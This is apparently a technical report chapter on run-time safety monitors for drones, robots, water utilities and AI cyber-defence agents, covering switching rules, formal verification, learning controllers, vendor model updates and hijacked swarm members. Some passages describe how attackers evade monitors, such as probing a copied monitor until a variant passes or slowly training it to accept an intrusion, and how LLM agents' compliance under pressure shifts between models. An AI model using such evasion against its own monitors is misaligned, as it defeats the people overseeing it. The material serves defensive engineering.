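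### Switching while the backup can still work

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University described in a 1996 report. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives its switching rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

u = u_des if the predicted next state is in S, otherwise u = u_b

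Here u_des is the command the controller wants to send, u_b is the backup's command and S is the safe set.

Safety depends on how engineers define S. A state belongs in S only if the backup, starting from that state, can keep the system out of trouble from then on. It isn't enough that nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time.

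With S defined this way, a system that starts in S stays in S and therefore remains safe. At each step, the monitor lets the controller's command through if it would keep the system in S. Otherwise the backup takes over, and it can keep any system that starts in S inside it. Either way, the system is still in S at the next step, where the same argument applies. The argument doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it holds equally for a hand-written program, a neural network or a newly installed version. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the controller.

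The argument still requires an accurate prediction and a timely switch. Suppose a drone is flying towards a cliff at 10 m/s and its backup brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the handover takes another 0.2, the drone may travel three more metres before it starts braking, so the monitor's threshold must be at least 13 metres. With a threshold of 10 metres, the drone could hit the cliff at about 5.5 m/s even if the monitor detected the danger and selected the right backup.

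### What the aviation standard asks for

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, applies this idea to aircraft, mainly uncrewed ones. The untrusted part, which the standard calls the "complex function", can be any hardware or software developed outside the accepted aviation processes. Four trusted parts surround it. An input manager checks sensor data before the other trusted parts use it, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects which commands reach the aircraft, and one or more recovery functions supply the alternative commands.

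Under the standard, engineers also work out the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and the conditions in which a recovery function can deal with it. Only the overlap counts as covered, and the aircraft may rely on the system only there. For example, if a drone's recovery function is a parachute that needs 30 metres to open, there is no coverage at 20 metres, even if the monitor can detect a dead motor at that height.

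Manufacturers must set a trigger threshold inside the true safety limit and account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. An overly cautious threshold, such as 40 metres from the cliff, would keep the drone very safe but make it of little use for inspecting cliffs. ASTM tells designers to aim for an acceptable false alarm rate but doesn't give a figure. It also tells them to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth between the controller and the backup.

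The current edition also lets manufacturers upgrade the untrusted part after certification with as little change to the approval as possible, which is much of the appeal for anyone with a trained controller. But it warns them not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller. This is good advice because no real monitor catches everything, and a controller that misbehaves more often gives the monitor more chances to fail.

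### Trimming a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch discards the controller's whole command, even if a small correction would have been enough. A control barrier function allows that smaller correction. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. A filter then permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. If the controller's command breaks this rule, the filter substitutes the closest command that obeys it. The nearer the system is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. At worst, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

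Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a corridor and must stay at least a metre apart. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 1, and dh/dt is minus their closing speed. With α at 0.5 per second, the rule becomes

closing speed ≤ 0.5 × (d − 1)

Two robots five metres apart may close at up to 2 m/s. At three metres the limit is 1 m/s, and at one metre they may not close at all. If each robot's controller commands 1.5 m/s toward the other, the filters do not intervene until the robots are seven metres apart, and then slow them smoothly.

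The example assumes that the robots can change speed as quickly as needed. Following the limit exactly requires them to reduce their closing speed at a rate of α²h, which is 1 m/s² at five metres. If an engineer wanted the robots to approach faster and raised α to 5, they could close at 20 m/s from the same distance, but would then need to slow at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. The inequality does not account for whether the robots can brake that hard, so the limit, like the Simplex safe set, has to reflect what the machine can physically do.

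Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier methods change the controller's commands smoothly and as little as possible. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that barrier filters can suffer from chattering too, and that solving an optimisation problem at every step burdens a small computer. It recommends Simplex for machines with little computing power. The paper also proposes a new version of Simplex, so its comparison may favour Simplex, but the computing load is a real constraint on a small drone.

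### Eight drones ordered to one point

A monitor can also decide when to intervene by computing the reachable set (all the states a system could reach within a given time) and checking whether it contains a collision. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tried this outdoors with eight small drones, each carrying a Raspberry Pi computer and a cheap, low-power radio.

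Every half second, each drone uses its estimated position and velocity, with an allowance for GPS error, to compute a box that should contain its movements over the next four seconds. It broadcasts this box to the other drones and compares the boxes it receives with its own, without a central computer. If any overlap its own, the drone brakes and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear.

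The first box is crude and usually too large, so the program splits the four seconds into smaller and smaller steps to tighten it. Phillips and colleagues allowed 5 milliseconds for this, but in the first phase of flights it took up to 16, because the program started another round of tightening whenever any time was left. They then had it predict whether the next round would fit in the remaining time. In the second phase, the longest times were between 4.7 and 5.3 milliseconds.

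To test the system, the ground station interrupted an ordinary mission and ordered all the drones to the same point at the same altitude. The drones detected and avoided all 140 forced collisions, detecting them an average of 3.2 seconds ahead.

This evidence is unusually good for the field. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent conference papers on controlling or verifying swarms and found that only 8 per cent included any outdoor experiment, and only 1 per cent (about three papers) involved flying more than three drones outdoors.

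The 140 flights count each vehicle separately, however, and include only six flights by the full swarm of eight. If all 140 were independent trials, having no failures would put the failure rate below about 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But drones in the same flight share the weather, the radio conditions and the command that sends them towards one another, so their results may not be independent. If only the six swarm flights count as independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 39 per cent.

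The radio is more worrying, because only about 60 per cent of the expected messages arrived. Phillips and colleagues calculate that at least one of five consecutive messages gets through 99 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99. This assumes that losses are independent, but a drone that turns its antenna away or flies behind a tree may lose five messages in a row for the same reason.

Messages also arrived late. The average delay in one eight-drone flight was between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, but in the second phase the worst delay for each drone ranged from 1.9 to 2.8 seconds. A box that arrives 2.8 seconds late has only 1.2 seconds left before it expires. To fit five messages into the warning time, the drones must send them at intervals of no more than

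(4 − delay) / 4 seconds

With a delay of half a second, messages can be up to 0.875 seconds apart, so the chosen interval of 0.5 seconds is well within the limit. With a delay of 2.8 seconds, the limit falls to 0.3 seconds, so the chosen interval is too long and the 99 per cent figure no longer applies. The formula printed in the paper adds the delay instead of subtracting it, apparently by mistake. Anyone who copied it would send messages less often as the radio delay grew.

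In this system, a drone carries on when it hears nothing. It could instead brake whenever a neighbour had been silent for four seconds, which means eight lost messages in a row. But with seven neighbours and 40 per cent of messages lost at random, those losses alone would make each drone stop about once every three minutes. Neither choice is attractive, and a better radio would help more than a better algorithm. Phillips and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, estimating that each drone's computer could check thousands of neighbours but that the network would fail long before that.

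The boxes are also less certain than the term "reachable set" suggests, because the simple motion model projects each drone forward at its current velocity. A hovering drone that receives a new order can accelerate out of its box before the four seconds are up. This may matter little in practice, since the next box, half a second later, takes the new speed into account.

In other situations the boxes are too large. Each box covers a drone's positions over the full four seconds, so if one drone followed another at 10 m/s, 30 metres behind, their boxes would overlap and the follower would brake, even though the two would never meet. The method worked well for slow drones spread over a field, but a fast, tight formation would probably trigger constant braking.

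### How much does the monitor have to catch?

In the search-and-rescue design by Giacomossi and colleagues, each drone's safety monitor runs on its own hardware, so a crash in the swarm software can't disable it. The monitor also has its own physical connection to the flight controls, which keeps a flood of messages on the main data network from blocking an emergency command.

In one scenario, a motor loses 40 per cent of its thrust. The monitor has 50 milliseconds to detect the fault and another 50 to limit the drone's speed and shift the work to other motors. The drone's health state changes from nominal to degraded, and the swarm receives the update within 200 milliseconds. The drones share out tasks through a kind of auction in which each bids its cost for a task. A degraded drone's cost for any task that needs agility becomes infinite, so its neighbours take over its search area by the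 half-second mark. The degraded drone can still serve as a radio relay.

The timing is tight. Giacomossi and colleagues also consider a worse fault, in which a 10 kg drone suddenly has 60 newtons less thrust on one side. With the dimensions they give, it starts to roll with an angular acceleration of 120 radians per second squared. The drone passes 30 degrees, their limit for recovery, after

√(2 × 0.524 / 120) ≈ 0.093 seconds

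The design allows 100 milliseconds to detect a fault and respond. The paper puts the limit between 80 and 150 milliseconds, depending on the drone, but by its own example figures the response would come about 7 milliseconds too late.

Their main calculation asks what share of faults the monitor must catch. They call this share its coverage, C. They assume that a flight computer goes wrong about once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor's own hardware fails dangerously once in 100 million. An uncontrolled crash has to be rarer than one in ten million hours, so

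10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

which requires C above 0.9991. The monitor may miss at most nine faults in every 10,000. To demonstrate that at 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to inject about 3,300 representative faults and see it catch every one. That seems feasible, though Giacomossi and colleagues have left it to future work, along with building and flying the drone.

But the 10⁻⁴ in this sum is a rate of flight-computer faults. The monitor is also supposed to protect the drone from the swarm planner, the complicated and unpredictable software that made a monitor necessary in the first place. If the planner issued an unsafe command every 100 hours, and each one that slipped through caused a crash, the same coverage would leave

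10⁻² × 0.0009 = 9 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour

This is 90 times the target. To meet the target, the monitor would have to miss no more than nine in a million unsafe commands, or the planner would have to make such a mistake less than about once per year of continuous flight. Giacomossi and colleagues give no rate for the planner's mistakes. They also compare the resulting collision risk with a limit of one in ten million hours, although their own hazard table allows a collision of several drones only once in a billion hours.

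It is also unclear how the monitor would recognise a bad plan, since none of the rules behind its health ratings compares a drone's path with its neighbours' paths. If the planner sends two healthy drones to the same point, as Phillips and colleagues deliberately arranged, every rating stays nominal. Protection then comes from a collision-avoidance program that has the same low assurance level as the planner and runs on the same computer. The monitor might catch almost no dangerous plans.

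### When one robot's safe stop endangers another

F3269 is written for a single system. It allows several monitors on an aircraft as long as they don't compete to send the same command. Monitors on two different drones meet this condition, since each controls only its own drone's motors, but they can still cause a collision.

If a second drone is flying eight metres behind the one approaching the cliff, also at 10 m/s, the leader's braking can cause a collision. The leader's monitor triggers at 13 metres and the leader brakes at 5 m/s², as intended. If the follower takes a second to learn of this and react, it travels 10 metres before braking equally hard, and it hits the leader. Each monitor worked as designed, but the leader's safe set did not account for the drone behind.

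The leader could brake at 2.5 m/s² instead. The follower, still reacting a second late but braking at 5 m/s², would then stay at least 5.5 metres away. But the leader would need 20 metres to stop, so its monitor would have to trigger at 23 metres from the cliff instead of 13. Leaving at least 10 metres between the drones would also work, if the mission allows a looser formation. In either case, the proof for one drone depends on how soon and how hard another can brake.

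Each of the two robots in the corridor similarly depends on the other's filter. When they are two metres apart, the rule lets them close at 0.5 m/s, or 0.25 m/s each. If one robot's filter fails and it keeps coming at 1.5 m/s, the other can obey its share of the rule and still be hit. To stay safe on its own, it would have to back away, perhaps into a third robot.

Landing or flying home can also endanger the rest of a swarm. A drone that lands when its navigation fails may descend through the drones below it. Giacomossi and colleagues give each returning drone its own altitude, which should prevent many collisions when the whole swarm comes home at once. However, a drone may have to cross other drones' altitudes to reach its own, and must do so again to land. Even a robot that stops without touching anything can impede the others, as when stuck robots held Winfield and Nembrini's swarm in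 place. A swarm's safe fallback therefore has to be a manoeuvre that the group can survive, even when several members perform it together. A monitor also needs truthful information about its neighbours, which a hijacked drone might not send.

### Proving the monitor correct

If safety depends entirely on the monitor, the monitor's own code should be formally verified. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) does this for a wheeled robot intended for inspections at nuclear sites. Ordinary unverified software navigates, and a separate program stops the robot when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres. That program has a single plan, only a few lines long, and a model checker explored everything the program could do.

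A second proof shows that after any stop request, the code between the navigation software and the wheels sets every speed command to zero. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped each time.

The model checker confirmed that whenever the program believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. ("Beliefs" here are entries in the program's memory.) This doesn't guarantee that the robot stops in time, because a robot that stopped only after hitting a barrel would also satisfy the property. At half a metre per second, the robot covers the five-centimetre margin in a tenth of a second, so a slow laser scan or a late message could use up all of it. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their model checker can't handle explicit deadlines and that their proofs don't cover sensor errors or message delays.

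In the prototype, the monitor also shares the laser scanner and the computer with the software it supervises, so a dirty lens could blind both. Benjumea and colleagues plan to separate the two in a final version. They accept that a simple hardware cut-off could do what the monitor does now. The approach would be more valuable for fallbacks that a cut-off can't perform, such as driving back to the door when stopping would leave the robot somewhere hazardous.

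Until recently, proving properties of ordinary working code took years of expert effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that it now takes far less. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software on huge numbers of semi-random inputs. Each test became a mathematical statement that the program won't crash on any input up to a set size, which Claude then proved for the compiled code.

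Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. No person has to read them. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models for this reason, since a small, trusted checking program rejects any invalid step, however plausible it looks.

The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that a typical program had about 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, matches its published specification, which is a much stronger result than proving that it doesn't crash.

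A drone's monitor could well be smaller than these programs, so proving code correct now looks practical for more than spacecraft and nuclear plants. For a defensive cyber product, proving only that the code won't crash would still be worthwhile, because these proofs rule out the kind of mistake behind the CrowdStrike crashes.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply to 239 specific ways into the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A monitor's engineers would also need to prove that it responds within its deadline, because a guarantee that a program finishes without crashing doesn't establish that it finishes within 50 milliseconds.

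They would also have to state the right property. Language models can help here too. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) used an earlier Claude model to turn plain-language requirements into properties that a verification tool could check, and tested the method on nine control systems from Lockheed Martin. But a proof checker can't check whether such a translation is faithful or whether the original requirement was right. It would accept a proof that the drone's monitor triggers 10 metres from the cliff, even if the figure should be 13. Somebody has to measure the delays and the brakes to find the 13.

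## Can a controller that changes in service be assured?

A run-time monitor lets engineers replace a controller without repeating the safety proof, but only for hazards the monitor can detect. A monitor on the water utility's chlorine pump can cap the dose, but it can't detect whether a new version of the cyber agent is more likely to isolate the wrong workstation. The team needs evidence about the controller itself to assess that risk, and changing the controller may invalidate that evidence.

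How much evidence is lost depends on the kind of change. People use words like "adaptive" and "learning" for four quite different arrangements.

| Controller | What changes | Evidence that survives | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical adaptive controller | A few numbers in a fixed formula | A stability proof, while its assumptions hold | Tests that relied on particular values of those numbers |
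| Network trained and then frozen | Nothing, until engineers release a retrained version | The requirements and the list of properties to check | Proofs and tests of the old version |
| Controller that learns in operation | Its behaviour, possibly every hour | Proofs about fixed limits around it | Its performance record |
| Language-model agent on a supplier's model | The whole model, sometimes without notice | Proofs about its permissions and about monitors outside the model | Every test of how it behaves |

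### Tuning a few numbers

A drone that retunes itself after chipping a propeller may need to adjust only one number. Let x be its tilt from level, in tens of degrees, and suppose that the damage makes any tilt grow unless the motors correct it:

dx/dt = 2x + u

Here u is the correction. The controller isn't given the value 2, which depends on the damage. It applies u = −kx and raises k at the rate dk/dt = x² for as long as the drone is tilted.

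Engineers can prove that this works with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and that the system's own motion can never increase. A suitable one is

V = ½x² + ½(k − 3)²

dV/dt = x(2x − kx) + (k − 3)x² = −x²

Since V never rises, neither x nor k can grow without limit. V also can't fall below zero, so it can't keep losing x² forever, and the tilt must die away. The 3 appears only in the proof, and any number above 2 would work there. If worse damage changed the 2 to a 5, the same argument would work with a 6. The proof therefore covers every value that k takes in flight.

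A stable drone can still crash, however. If x starts at 1 and k at 0, x² + (k − 2)² stays equal to 5, so the tilt grows from 10 degrees to about 22 before it starts to shrink. A drone flying close enough to a wall to hit it at 20 degrees would crash.

The proof also assumes that the damage stays constant, the motors respond instantly and the sensor is exact. Sensor error is a particular problem because k can only rise. In this example k settles at about 4.2, but if vibration then keeps the tilt reading about one degree away from zero, k rises by 0.01 every second even though nothing is wrong. If the motors respond 0.05 seconds late, a k above about 30 makes the drone oscillate more and more violently, and k would reach 30 in about 43 minutes. Designers usually switch off the adaptation for small errors and cap k, and then have to prove stability again with those additions.

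### What a verifier proves about a frozen network

Engineers can analyse the exact file of a frozen network that they will release, although the network has no short formula that they could work through with algebra. A neural network verifier takes the network, a range for each input and a requirement on the output. It tries to prove that the output meets the requirement for every combination of inputs within those ranges, or to find a combination for which it doesn't.

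Suppose a tiny network converts the distance x to an obstacle, between 0 and 2 metres, into a speed y in metres per second. It has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂

The speed y must never exceed 1.5. Over the whole range, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y lies somewhere between −1 and 2, which is too loose to prove the requirement. The estimate is loose because it treats the neurons as independent, although both depend on x. The verifier therefore splits the range at one metre. Below one metre, h₂ is zero and y = x, which is at most 1. Above one metre, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The speed never exceeds 1, so the requirement holds.

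Each neuron can double the number of cases. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so practical tools use tighter estimates to rule out most of them without checking each one.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, is the field's historical test case. It has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five possible turn advisories. A property might require that a network never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition now gives each of the 186 checks 116 seconds, so the whole set fits into six hours.

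The best tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

Those totals are a poor guide to how much each proof covers. One set of image classifiers was checked for giving the same answer when a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set, of controllers with two to six inputs, was checked for safety properties across the whole range of states. Complete coverage is therefore a realistic aim for a controller that reads a few sensors, but not yet for a drone's camera-based obstacle detector.

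In one set of problems, the task is to check a Lyapunov function for a neural controller that flies a simplified quadrotor. A small network approximates the quadrotor's motion, so somebody still has to show that the approximation is close enough. More generally, a bound on one output doesn't guarantee a safe flight, because each output affects the next input. The underwater inspection vehicle in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* needed separate analyses of its sonar networks and of the whole control loop, with reachable sets computed during the mission to allow for uncertain surroundings.

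Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The winner made one such error and another tool made 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, built in two months by developers using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, with 3,108 problems settled and no recorded errors. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can check. Until then, a team with a safety-critical network would be wise to run two unrelated tools.

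### How hard is verification in principle?

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether some permitted input to a neural network produces a given kind of output is, in general, an NP-complete problem. No known method solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time.

Researchers often went further and assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Claims that network verification must take exponential time can no longer rest on that hypothesis. The NP-completeness result still stands, and whether P equals NP remains open.

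The refutation doesn't make large networks easy to verify. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time for n variables as roughly exp(n/√log n). Even for a million variables, √log n is only about 3.7, so the exponent remains enormous. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes that some forms of the problem are PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be harder than NP-complete, for quantized networks, which use low-precision numbers and so suit small onboard computers.

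These are worst cases, and the competition shows that many useful problems are manageable. If engineers retrain a small network, the old proofs no longer apply, but they can reuse the list of properties and rerun the verifier overnight.

### Learning within fixed limits

If a controller learns every hour, engineers don't have time to assure it again after each change. They can instead prove properties of the limits that learning can't alter. In shielded reinforcement learning, they work out in advance which actions are safe in each state, and the agent may choose only among those.

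Suppose a learning agent runs the pump that fills a utility's water tower, which holds 10 units. The level rises by at most 2 units an hour with the pump on and falls by at most 2 with it off. To protect the motor, each decision lasts two hours. Switching the pump on could therefore add 4 units, so the shield permits it only at level 6 or below. The shield permits switching it off only at level 4 or above, because the level could then fall by 4. Between 4 and 6 the agent can choose either action and learn, for example, when electricity is cheapest, but outside that range it has only one choice. The tower therefore never overflows or runs dry, whatever the agent learns and even while it is experimenting.

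The proof depends on the figure of 2 units an hour, which a burst main would exceed, and on an accurate reading of the level. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) points out that existing guarantees for imperfect monitors assume random errors with known rates. Someone who falsifies the level reading can choose when it is wrong.

Engineers can also restrict what the agent may learn. They might let it change the pumping schedule but not the alarm thresholds. In the drone example, they could keep k between 3 and 20 and check that whole range before release, including the effect of k changing within it.

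A third option is staged release. The agent learns on a copy of the controller, and engineers freeze a candidate, test it, and run it alongside the old version without letting it control anything. If it performs well, they give it control of one pump, and later the rest. This turns a controller that learns continually into a series of frozen ones, so it adapts more slowly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers an argument pattern for such a series, in which the team compares each version with the previous one and argues separately that the team can return to the old version.

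Comparing only consecutive versions is risky, though. If each weekly release fails 1 per cent more often than the last, an increase too small for any test to detect, the failure rate after a year is 1.01⁵², or about 1.68, times the original. The team should also compare each release with the first approved version.

### Recognising unfamiliar situations

Even a controller that never changes can encounter a situation its training didn't cover. An out-of-distribution monitor is meant to detect this and hand control to a person or a fallback.

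Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built a monitor for a defender in a simulated company network. They trained it against two attackers. "Meander" takes over each part of the network before moving to the next, while "B_line" already knows the layout and heads straight for the server that keeps operations running. For each attacker, they recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, or a million examples of the network's state before and after each of the defender's actions. In use, the monitor raises an alarm if the latest change never followed the same state and action in the recordings. The defender then restores the affected machine to an earlier safe state.

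When tested against the attacker it had been trained on, the monitor raised an alarm in 15 of 1,000 episodes for Meander and 1 of 1,000 for B_line. A stricter rule, which also flagged changes with a recorded probability below one in 100,000, raised alarms in all 1,000 Meander episodes and 782 of the 1,000 B_line episodes, because 100 steps usually include at least one such change.

When Meander switched to B_line partway through an episode, the monitor detected the switch at the next step. The defender restored the machine and changed to its B_line policy, and no episode had more than two unfamiliar changes. If the defender skipped the restoration, unfamiliar changes continued even under the right policy. Samaddar and colleagues then removed all the defender's knowledge of B_line. The monitor still detected the switch promptly, but unfamiliar changes continued because the defender had no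 suitable policy.

These are good results for a simulator. Even so, 15 alarms in 100,000 steps would mean about one every five days if the agent acted once a minute, and each would reset a machine that an operator might be using. The monitor would also treat newly installed software as just as unfamiliar as a new attack.

A deliberate attacker is harder to guard against than this kind of drift. If a monitor misses 1 per cent of unfamiliar situations, new software has a 1 per cent chance of getting past it. An attacker with a copy of the monitor can test variations in private until one gets past, which takes about a hundred attempts, and then use that one every time.

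*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. A detector caught every manipulated image when the attacker ignored it, but none when the attacker took it into account. The attack on the image classifier still succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time.

The network monitor has a similar weakness because it checks each change separately. An attacker who assembled a new plan entirely from familiar steps would raise no alarm. Samaddar and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may invent a strategy during the attack, and they want to add online learning. This would help with new attackers, but it would also let a patient attacker gradually train the monitor to treat an intrusion as normal.

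### When the supplier changes the model

Many language-model agents run on a model that belongs to another company. Even if the utility keeps its agent's instructions, memory and permissions the same, the agent may behave differently after the supplier updates the model.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured this in 5,760 runs in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, the same role description and memories of resisting pressure. Each agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then made a workplace decision and responded to someone who argued against it.

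Every model's stated intention in every run was strong compliance, but actual compliance was 97.1 per cent for Gemma, 94.5 per cent for DeepSeek and 93.8 per cent for GLM. Replacing Gemma with GLM would more than double the violation rate, from 2.9 to 6.2 per cent, and asking the agent about its intentions would not reveal the increase. The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but made no clear difference to the others. Telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed and that it should hold to its principles did not clearly improve any model's compliance.

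The differences between models are small, and the one between Gemma and DeepSeek is barely distinguishable from chance. The tests also used multiple-choice questions, not actions on a network. But the differences are enough to show that good instructions don't ensure that one model's test result will hold for another.

Naming a fixed model version doesn't entirely solve the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in August and September 2025 that degraded Claude's answers although the models hadn't changed. One fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's evaluations and trial releases to small groups didn't detect the faults.

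A customer might have missed them too. At the initial rate, a hundred independent test requests would have had a 55 per cent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. But follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so a hundred requests in one conversation might have been little more likely to reach a wrong server than a single request.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers write down the behaviour they depend on, group their tests by type of risk and block an update if any group falls below its threshold. Separate groups matter because an improvement in one area can hide a decline in another. In the paper's trial with Claude models, database and login code stayed fairly stable while structured data output often changed. The trial used only 25 prompts, each run three to five times, and the thresholds were guesses. If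 the utility's agent handled 500 staged incidents without wrongly isolating a control station, that would support a failure rate below about 0.6 per cent. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends repeating a fixed set of tests after changes to the model, prompts or reference documents.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its model version changes, until it passes validation again. This is sensible for an agent that approves invoices, but suspending a cyber defence agent leaves the network less protected. The utility would need the old version or a set of fixed rules to take over.

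The old version won't always be available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. If the utility ran the replacement alongside the old model continuously for those 60 days without a failure, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the replacement fails less than about once every 480 hours. The utility could avoid the deadline by running an open-weight model on its own computers. That may be worth some loss of ability for an agent with power over a control network.

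### Agreeing on changes in advance

Repeating the whole assurance case after each update would discourage useful updates, including security fixes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes marking the claims that a change could affect and estimating what renewing their evidence would require. After an update, only those claims would need to be reviewed again.

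When a controller changes, it is hard to know which assurance claims to reopen. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that local checks may be enough if a new component keeps the same interface contract. But if the contract for a chlorine controller specifies only the range of doses and the response time, a retrained version could meet both and still wear out the valve by adjusting it ten times as often. The contract has to include everything the rest of the plant relies on, even if nobody has written it down before. For AI models in general, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that each certificate state the model version it covers and which changes require a new evaluation, but finds no consensus yet on which changes those should be.

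The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a process for approving future changes to medical devices that use AI. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan in the device's marketing submission. The plan sets out the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each one.

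A plan for the chlorine controller might allow monthly retraining on recent water-quality data, with the same inputs and permitted doses. Each version would have to pass a verifier's check of its output range, match the first approved version on a year of stored data, and run for 30 days without controlling the valve. New sensors, wider dose limits or a different type of network would need fresh approval.

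This seems workable for a small network that engineers retrain and freeze, because they can describe the changes precisely and check each result. It would also force them to decide what counts as an acceptable update before they have a new version they want to release. But validation is harder for a water plant than for a medical manufacturer, which can often test a new version on many patients' records. A water plant has few records of dangerous failures, and data from one plant may not apply to another with different pipes and pumps. Several industrial standards also discourage AI in safety functions, so the natural first use is a controller that saves energy or chemicals while a conventional system enforces the limits.

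A controller that keeps learning could fit only if the plan fixed its limits and the tests for each release. A hosted language model fits badly because its supplier decides what to change and may not tell the utility. The utility can't describe a change in advance if it doesn't know about it.

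## What if a member of the swarm is hijacked or lies?

Phillips and colleagues flew drones outdoors that each broadcast boxes describing their own movements and compared these boxes to avoid collisions. A hijacked drone that broadcast a false box could fly at a neighbour without triggering an alarm, even if the neighbour's computer made every calculation correctly. A safety argument that assumes honest neighbours would therefore fail even if its proofs were sound.

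*A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* points out that redundancy protects a swarm from failures that do not influence other robots. Spare robots therefore don't solve the problem of a Byzantine robot, which influences the others by sending false or inconsistent information because of a fault or an attack.

Suppose five search drones estimate the wind speed by repeatedly averaging their figures. Four start with 5 m/s, but the fifth has been hijacked and always reports 25 m/s. After one round, the honest drones estimate (4 × 5 + 25) / 5 = 9 m/s. Each further round closes a fifth of their remaining gap to 25, so after ten rounds they estimate about 23 m/s and may abandon the search even though the wind is light. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) warns that one robot reporting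 a constant value can pull a whole swarm to that value in this way.

An analyst might be able to estimate how often a wind sensor gets stuck at a reading of 25, but not how often somebody will choose to attack. The analyst therefore has to state in the safety argument which attacks the swarm can withstand and how many hostile members it can tolerate.

### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | What the swarm loses | How many robots it affects | What helps |
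|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite-positioning signals | Correct positions, even from honest drones | Possibly every drone in the area | Cross-checks against cameras and other sensors |
| Jamming | Messages, and sometimes positions too | Possibly every robot in the area | A fallback that needs no radio |
| False membership, or a Sybil attack | A fair count of who reported what | One robot can appear as many | Control over who gets an identity or a vote |
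| Captured robot | The truth of that robot's messages | One at a time, or all of them if they share a flaw | Agreement rules, removal, and a safeguard outside the software |

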